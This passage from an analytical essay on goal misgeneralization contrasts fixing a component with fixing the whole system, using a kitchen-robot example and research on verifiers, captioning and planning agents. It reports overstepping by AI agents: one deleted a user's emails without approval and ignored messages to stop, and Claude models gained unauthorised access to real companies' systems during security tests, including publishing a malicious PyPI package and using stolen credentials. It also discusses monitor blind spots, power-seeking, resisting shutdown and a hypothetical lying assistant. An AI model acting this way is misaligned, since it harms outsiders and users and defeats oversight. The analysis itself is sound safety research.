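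An ordinary success rate combines failures from unclear instructions with failures from missing skills. This procedure separates them, so that the agent can ask a question about the first kind and get more training for the second. In a task with a cup and two bins marked "clean" and "dirty", an earlier verifier without calibration raised success by 45 percentage points on clear instructions but only 15 on ambiguous ones, because it was overconfident. Asking clarifying questions added another 15 points on the ambiguous ones. The paper's introduction reports a 30% improvement, which matches the sum of the two 15-point gains. Each condition had 20 trials, so 15 points equals three trials.

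### Checking the outcome and retraining the whole

The verifier in that system is also an example of a repair that fits system-level attribution. It compares the predicted outcome of the robot's action with what the person said, whichever part of the system caused a mismatch. If the kitchen robot's encoder returned the bin code for "sink", a verifier that received the original sentence could detect that the cup was going to end up in the bin and stop the arm.

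Such a check helps only if the verifier reads the sentence independently. If it blocks 80% of the 18 wrong deliveries and mistakenly blocks 5% of the 72 intended ones, the score rises from −18 to about +50. A verifier that relies on the same encoder receives the same wrong code, and because the cup's destination matches that code, it blocks nothing. A check that compares the outcome with the goal code has the same weakness, however accurate it is.

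The experiments by Yuan and colleagues don't test this directly. Their policy chose movements from camera images alone, so only the verifier received the instruction, and there was no instruction encoder for it to correct. The results are encouraging because they show that a verifier can steer a robot towards what a person asked for, but they don't show how many misreadings it would catch in a robot whose policy also reads the instruction.

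More varied training is the most direct system-level repair. Placing the coin at random in a small share of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization in CoinRun, and the kitchen equivalent would be demonstrations of cups going into the sink. Someone must first notice which situations are missing, however. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model to identify these situations in the maze game, where the agent learns to go to the top right corner because the cheese is always there during training.

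After two-thirds of the training, the researchers paused and showed 300 of the agent's runs to GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of their queries, it pointed out that the agent couldn't tell the cheese from its location, and it suggested moving the cheese. Training the agent in mazes with the cheese elsewhere would have been simpler, but the researchers wanted a method that would work when nobody can change the training environment. They ran the agent in such mazes without training it there, asked GPT-4 Turbo to pick the better run in each of 1,800 pairs, and trained a reward model on its answers. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes with the new reward.

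They repeated this for ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The method improved the agent's reward in the test mazes for seven sizes and matched ordinary training for three. It didn't help at the smallest size, where the cheese was in the corner in every training maze, so pursuing either one earned the same reward. Better feedback can help an agent learn from differences between two goals only if those differences occur in the training data.

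The last system-level repair is to reject bad targets before the agent pursues them. Zhao and colleagues built an evaluator for planning agents that generate their own intermediate targets. The evaluator estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach each target. Training pushes this estimate towards infinity for impossible targets, so the agent can discard them.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea in a grid game in which the agent must find a sword and a shield before fighting a monster. The agent can't put either item down, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any target in which it has no sword. About 3% of one agent's generated targets were situations that could never occur in the game, and another 5% were situations the agent could no longer reach. An evaluator can't learn to recognise impossible targets from successful journeys alone, because those journeys never include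 them. The researchers therefore also trained the evaluator on the agent's generated targets and on situations from other episodes. The agent then chose impossible targets much less often and did better on new layouts of the game.

In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao argues that such an evaluator reduces both goal misgeneralization and capability failures. It stops the agent from favouring problematic targets, and judging whether a target is reachable is a skill that also has to generalize. But the evaluator tests only whether a target can be reached, so it would pass the kitchen robot's wrong code, because a cup in the bin is easy to reach.

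An evaluator that rejects impossible targets could even do harm in the kitchen. When it rejects a target, the agent may generate another. If the first target was a meaningless code that would have made the arm stall, and the replacement is a valid code for the wrong place, the evaluator has turned a harmless failure into a wrong delivery. Rejecting impossible targets makes a robot more competent, and that improvement can also take it past the threshold for harmful competence.

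### Repairs that interfere with each other

The harm-weighted example treats the encoder and controller as independent, so a better encoder always helps. In a real system, one part may have adapted to another's mistakes. Suppose an encoder confuses "left" and "right", and the controller has learned to swap them back. The robot works, but if an engineer corrects only the encoder, every request that mentions left or right will fail.

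In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues measured effects of this kind in a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns them into possible captions without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the best caption. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of one part at a time, passed the corrected output to the remaining parts, and asked other people to judge the final captions for 1,000 photographs.

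| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detected activities | 57.1% |
| Detected objects | 69.1% |
| Detected objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three parts | 86.9% |

Correcting the detected activities made the captions slightly worse, whether or not the objects were corrected too. A fall of 0.7 points is only seven captions in 1,000, which would be weak evidence by itself, but individual cases show how a correction can make a caption worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After people removed the computer, the language model, which assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, wrote a caption about a person instead.

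The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most, but improving the reranker helped more. Nushi and colleagues discovered this before building anything by having people stand in for the improved part. The method needs outputs that people can read and correct, so it would suit an agent whose parts communicate in plain language better than a robot whose goal code is a list of numbers.

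Captioning systems no longer work this way, but robots still show similar effects. Yin and Zhang found that adding a steadier encoder to a robot barely helped until they also retrained the part that acts on its output. Watts and Cui tested CoVer, which adds a verifier to a robot policy. At every step, the verifier picks the best of 40 pairings of a reworded instruction and a possible movement. With the verifier, success fell from 24.5% to 21.6% on convoluted instructions and from 26.0% to 22.8% on natural ones. CoVer's developers reported improvements in their own tests, so a verifier doesn't always reduce success. Engineers should still measure the whole robot's performance after each repair, because a part that works well in one system may not improve another.

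### Recording both descriptions

An engineer who keeps records of failures doesn't have to choose between the two descriptions. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse. A *failure* occurs when a system does something other than what it should. An *error* is an incorrect state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error. The failure of a component is also a fault in the system that contains it, so one failure can lead to another.

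The kitchen robot's encoder failed when it returned the code for the bin. For the robot as a whole, that failure was a fault, which caused an error by giving the controller the wrong code. The robot itself failed when it put the cup in the bin. The module-level and system-level descriptions therefore belong to the same account of what happened, which also shows where each repair acts. A better encoder removes the fault, while a verifier that stops the arm leaves the fault in place but keeps the error from becoming a failure.

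An incident from February 2026 shows why both entries are useful. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had asked the AI agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account, which includes the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on the real one the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent three messages from a phone telling it to stop, then ran to the computer to shut it down. According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

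Yue says the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. An agent built on a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent replaces the earlier part with a summary. According to Yue, this summary left out the instruction to wait. There doesn't seem to be an independent analysis. The explanation also covers only why the deletions started, since the three messages telling the agent to stop arrived later.

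If Yue is right, the summary had a role like that of the kitchen robot's goal code, and the same chain applies:

| | Kitchen robot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| A component fails | The encoder returns the code for the bin | The summary omits the instruction to wait |
| The system is in error | The controller has the wrong code | The agent has a task without its condition |
| The system fails | The cup goes into the bin | The agent deletes emails without approval |

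The agent's efficiency at deleting emails was part of the problem, because a clumsier agent would have deleted fewer before Yue reached the computer.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes the same sequence in a constructed example. The user asks for suggestions and tells the agent not to act yet. In the summary, the task becomes deleting promotional and spam emails, and when the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. The paper proposes extracting conditions such as the instruction to wait and storing them separately from the summary, which is a module-level repair. A system-level repair would be an email program that deletes nothing until the user confirms. That would work even if the agent lost the condition in some other way or never understood it.

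Making agents better at their tasks is unlikely to produce either repair. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forcing models with very long memories to compact earlier barely changed their benchmark scores. But in real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A developer who judged the summaries only by benchmark scores could easily miss that they were losing the user's prohibitions.

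## Which risk claims survive each description?

Researchers who worry about goal misgeneralization usually make four claims about a system that competently pursues a wrong goal: it can do more harm than an incompetent one, it may resist correction or seek power, it may deceive the people in charge of it, and it becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. The kitchen robot on its way to the bin supports the first claim. It gives less support to the other three, because each depends on more than a misread instruction.

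### More harm than incompetence

The experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization* show that a skilled agent can do much worse than an unskilled one. The agent that followed the anti-expert did far worse than one moving at random. Another agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. Before it had learned anything, it rarely chopped a tree, and about ten usually remained. As it improved, it cleared every tree in most of its simulated environments, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a variant where a cleared forest couldn't grow back, the loss was permanent.

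Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can also have trivial consequences. The same researchers gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown variables, in which the model asked the user for the missing values before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked "What's 6?" and then gave the right answer. It had apparently learned to ask at least one question every time, which delayed the user by a few seconds. Incompetence can be disastrous, as when a robot drops a pan of hot oil, which does more harm than setting it down neatly on the wrong burner.

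The comparison therefore depends on how bad the outcome is, how far the system can take it and whether anyone can undo it. These are facts about what the whole system does, so they stay the same whether we call the error a wrong goal or a failed perception.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of arbitrarily bad states. A misreading can lead to them only if the goal code can represent very bad outcomes and the controller can bring them about. With the simulated arm that Colas and colleagues built, the worst misreading produces the wrong stack of blocks. An agent with a computer and an internet connection can go wrong in many more ways.

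### Resisting correction and seeking power

The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a robot with a simple errand has some reason to avoid being switched off.

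*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help agents achieve many different goals from the claim that agents will therefore pursue power. People often conflate the two when they discuss the instrumental convergence thesis. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. An argument for catastrophe needs the even stronger premise that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

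Power would help the kitchen robot, since the cup won't reach the bin if someone switches the robot off first. Whether this gives the robot a good reason to act depends largely on how long its goal lasts. Suppose there is a 1% chance during each delivery that someone switches it off for good. The robot could disable the switch beforehand, but the attempt has a 5% chance of going wrong and ending its work. If its goal is to put this one cup in the bin, it succeeds 99% of the time by ignoring the switch and 95% of the time by disabling it, so it should leave the switch alone. If its goal is to put 10,000 cups in the bin, it delivers about 99 on average by ignoring the switch and about 9,500 by disabling it.

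A misread instruction supplies only a short-lived goal, because the encoder returns the bin code for one request and the next request replaces it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) makes a similar distinction for systems in training, between goals limited to the current episode and goals that extend beyond it. It adds that a beyond-episode goal could develop from a tangle of local heuristics, so it needn't start as a clear plan. The encoder's tendency to send cups to the bin might be such a heuristic, but it would have to start guiding what the robot does between requests.

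Even if the robot does have a lasting goal, "do whatever the encoder returns", its misreading adds nothing to the risk that it will protect its switch, because a robot that never misread a sentence could have the same goal and the same reason to do so. That goal also wouldn't necessarily make the robot resist repair, since a robot that obeys whichever encoder it has would obey a better one too.

The exception is an instruction that sets a long task. If someone asks a software agent to spend a month deleting old files and it misreads which ones, its mistaken goal lasts for a month. It might have some reason to get around a lock on those files. Even so, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that assuming an agent will pursue power often doesn't help predict what it will do, because many of its options can't be ranked by how much power they give. The assumption is more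 useful for agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, and an agent choosing between a sink and a bin is far from that position.

### Deception

*Goal Misgeneralization* compares two hypothetical AI systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. One does its task as its designers intended. The other has an undesired goal, but it knows people may shut it down if it behaves badly, so it behaves well throughout training. Because the two act identically in training, even perfectly correct feedback doesn't determine which one training will produce. The paper adds that the deceptive system must know its actions aren't what people intended, since it would otherwise have no reason to deceive anyone.

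The kitchen robot lacks this knowledge, but an AI assistant in another of the paper's hypothetical examples has it. The assistant learns to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, but the assistant keeps recommending a restaurant and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. It lies because it knows what she wants and has a different goal. If it had simply misread "video call" as the name of the restaurant, it would have booked the table just as competently, but it would have had no reason to lie.

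This affects which safeguards work. The paper suggests examining a model's internal computation for signs that it knows its behaviour is unintended. That search would find nothing in the kitchen robot if its encoder returned the bin code and kept no trace of "sink". Asking the robot what it is doing might work better. If its answer comes from the goal code, it will say it is putting the cup in the bin, and the person will spot the mistake. If its answer comes from the original sentence, it will say "sink", which is false but isn't an attempt to deceive.

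An AI system can also mislead people because its training rewarded the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. It calls this *goal misspecification* and treats it separately from goal misgeneralization.

### Misalignment or mistake?

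Two of the risk areas that Google DeepMind uses to plan its safety work, misalignment and mistakes, also differ in what the AI system knows. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, define misalignment as cases where "the AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". In a mistake, a short sequence of outputs directly causes harm, but the system "did not know that the outputs would lead to harmful consequences" that the developer didn't intend. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

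The definitions concern harms far more serious than a lost cup, but by the same test the kitchen robot's error is a mistake, because the robot did not know that the person wanted the cup in the sink. Shah and colleagues' remedies for mistakes also fit. They include more capable AI, checks on the safety of each action, gradual deployment and keeping AI away from situations with extreme stakes. A better encoder would be an example of more capable AI.

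The classification becomes less certain because Shah and colleagues use a "very expansive notion" of knowing. It covers a model that has learned an "instinctive" bias and a model whose training has led it to honestly believe that a harmful action is good. An encoder that sends every cup to the bin might count as having an instinctive bias, and the robot's error would then be classified as misalignment even though what happened is the same.

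If the encoder produces identical codes for both sentences, and no other part of the robot registers that the person said "sink", it is hard to find anything that the robot knows and disregards. The robots that Jiang, Cao and colleagues tested are a harder case, because the requested object could usually be recovered from their internal activity while the arm went for another one. But a network can represent a request without representing that its own action conflicts with it. The 2025 paper allows for borderline cases like this, because it groups risks to help choose remedies and says that the groups can overlap.

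### When is a false belief evidence about goals?

A false belief is usually an excuse, but a poor one for someone who ignored plenty of evidence against it. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

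These models understood their instructions and kept working on the task, but they misjudged their situation, so they are more like the thermostat with the faulty sensor than the one with the slipped dial. On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic had reported three of the incidents and described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude apparently believed that its targets were part of a simulation. The September assessment retracted that explanation because it relied on what Claude said it believed. The assessment judged the behaviour misaligned, citing *biased reasoning*, which is interpreting evidence in ways that justify continuing, and *recklessness*, which is a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

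In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each output from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. The original model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way.

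Part of this gap is reasonable, because the model had been told that it was offline and the fresh copies saw each output without that context. But its confidence should not have lasted. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that its surroundings are simulated, then sees five independent signs that are each three times as likely on the real internet. The odds that it is on the real internet rise from 1:99 to 243:99, or a probability of 71%. The signs Mythos 5 saw weren't independent, since one elaborate simulation could explain many of them together, but it never ran systematic tests to check whether it was in one.

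Anthropic then replayed the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding more signs that the system was real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, with or without them. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

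If a false belief is the only reason for an action, doubt about the belief should make the action less likely. Doubt had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when it was nearly certain the belief was false. This suggests a problem with its priorities as well as its beliefs, because it gave too little weight to harming outsiders compared with finishing the task.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Further evidence that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect. When Anthropic added a banner saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's systems fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions involved only reading. An explicit note from the operator reduced the share to zero. The model's belief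 that it had permission therefore seems to have been a real reason for its behaviour. It was still careless, because it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

Some of Mythos 5's behaviour could also reflect a tendency to continue whatever the model was already doing, rather than its priorities. That tendency could have biased its reading of the evidence. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when three turns of the model's own activity followed it. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

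Mythos 5's stated belief could mislead an overseer even if the model did not intend to deceive. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the rest of the record. Safeguards against deliberate lies may therefore miss a system that has reasoned its way to a convenient but mistaken belief.

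DeepMind's division doesn't easily settle this case. The model said it was in a simulation, which sounds like a mistake. But the runs lasted for hours, not a short sequence of outputs. When Anthropic questioned copies of Mythos 5 shortly after it committed to the upload, up to 88% of answers acknowledged possible effects on the real world. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model knowingly did something that might be harmful, which would make this a case of misalignment.

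A misread instruction can raise the same suspicion. Suppose the kitchen robot reads "sink" correctly when the sink is closer than the bin, but as "bin" when the sink is farther away. This would suggest that something in the robot favours the easier job, although an encoder that also receives the camera image might produce the same pattern without any such preference. If the robot misreads "sink" equally often wherever the sink is, the errors are little evidence of what it is trying to do.

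### Does more capability make it worse?

If a robot often misreads instructions, a more skilful controller can make it more harmful, while a better encoder makes it less harmful. Whether greater capability adds to the danger therefore depends on which abilities improve. AI researchers were arguing about a version of this question long before robots could follow ordinary sentences.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) criticises a scenario in which a superintelligent AI programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks the scenario contradicts itself because the AI is supposed to be too intelligent for anyone to stop, yet it believes that benevolence could mean doing something to people violently against their will. Bill Hibbard raised a similar objection in 2006 to an imagined AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces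 because it has learned to associate smiles with happiness. Hibbard argued that an AI clever enough to control the galaxy could surely distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

Loosemore blames these scenarios on a hidden assumption, the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", that an AI would never question its own conclusions. A capable AI would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protested that they had never meant the drip, it should suspect an error in its own reasoning. Loosemore also suggests including code that checks the AI's goals against its programmers' stated intentions.

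*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies that this misunderstands Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Loosemore criticises. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI listens to the protests and understands that its programmers now consider its goal a mistake, but it carries on because they never programmed it to want what they want.

The two sides disagree about whether better reasoning can correct a goal. Loosemore treats the drip as a faulty conclusion, which an intelligent system should revise. The reply treats the goal as the purpose that the reasoning serves, so more intelligence only helps the AI to achieve it. If a system acquires its goals before it can understand its makers, its later understanding need not change those goals. Code that makes the AI check with its programmers doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Yudkowsky objects that an AI might satisfy the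 check by rewiring its programmers' brains so that they approve, and Loosemore answers that it would have to ask them before doing that too.

Loosemore's argument works better for misread instructions than for the dopamine drip. The encoder's reading of "sink" is a conclusion about what someone said, so a better understanding of language should make it more accurate, whereas an AI that understands the request and doesn't care hasn't misread anything. But Loosemore assumes that a system's intelligence is available to all its parts, and a robot's arm could become far more skilful while its encoder stayed frozen. This matters less for an AI able to overpower humanity, which would presumably need a good grasp of language to do so.

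Current models add evidence about both understanding and behaviour. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model said no, saying that its goal would be to save lives, not cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad argues that misgeneralization becomes narrower and less likely as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations.

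That answer supports Loosemore's claim about understanding, but it is weak evidence of what a model would do many hours into a difficult task. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 also gave sensible answers about evidence that the working model explained away, so a system can have the relevant understanding and still fail to use it while working on a task.

Anthropic's comparisons also don't show a steady rise in harm with capability. In simulated versions of the security test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 21 to 39% for four Claude 4 models. The later Mythos 5.1, the most capable model compared, did so in 33%. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because the models were right whenever they concluded that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic thinks training explains part of the difference. For Mythos 5's final training, it left out some exercises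 that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and it now considers the omission a mistake.

Better judgement would have prevented the attack, but capability still determined how much damage the misjudgement could do. Mythos 5 tried many email providers, searched for a phone number and looked for money before it managed to register on PyPI, and a weaker model might have failed at any of these steps.

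The table applies the four claims to the kitchen robot under each description.

| Claim | The whole robot pursued a wrong goal | The encoder misread the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| It can do more harm than incompetence | True if the outcome is bad enough | True to the same extent |
| It will resist correction or seek power | Needs a goal that outlasts the instruction | The misreading doesn't supply one |
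| It will deceive people | Needs knowledge that the action is unintended | The misreading doesn't supply it |
| Greater capability makes it worse | True if acting improves and reading doesn't | True in the same case, but better reading helps |
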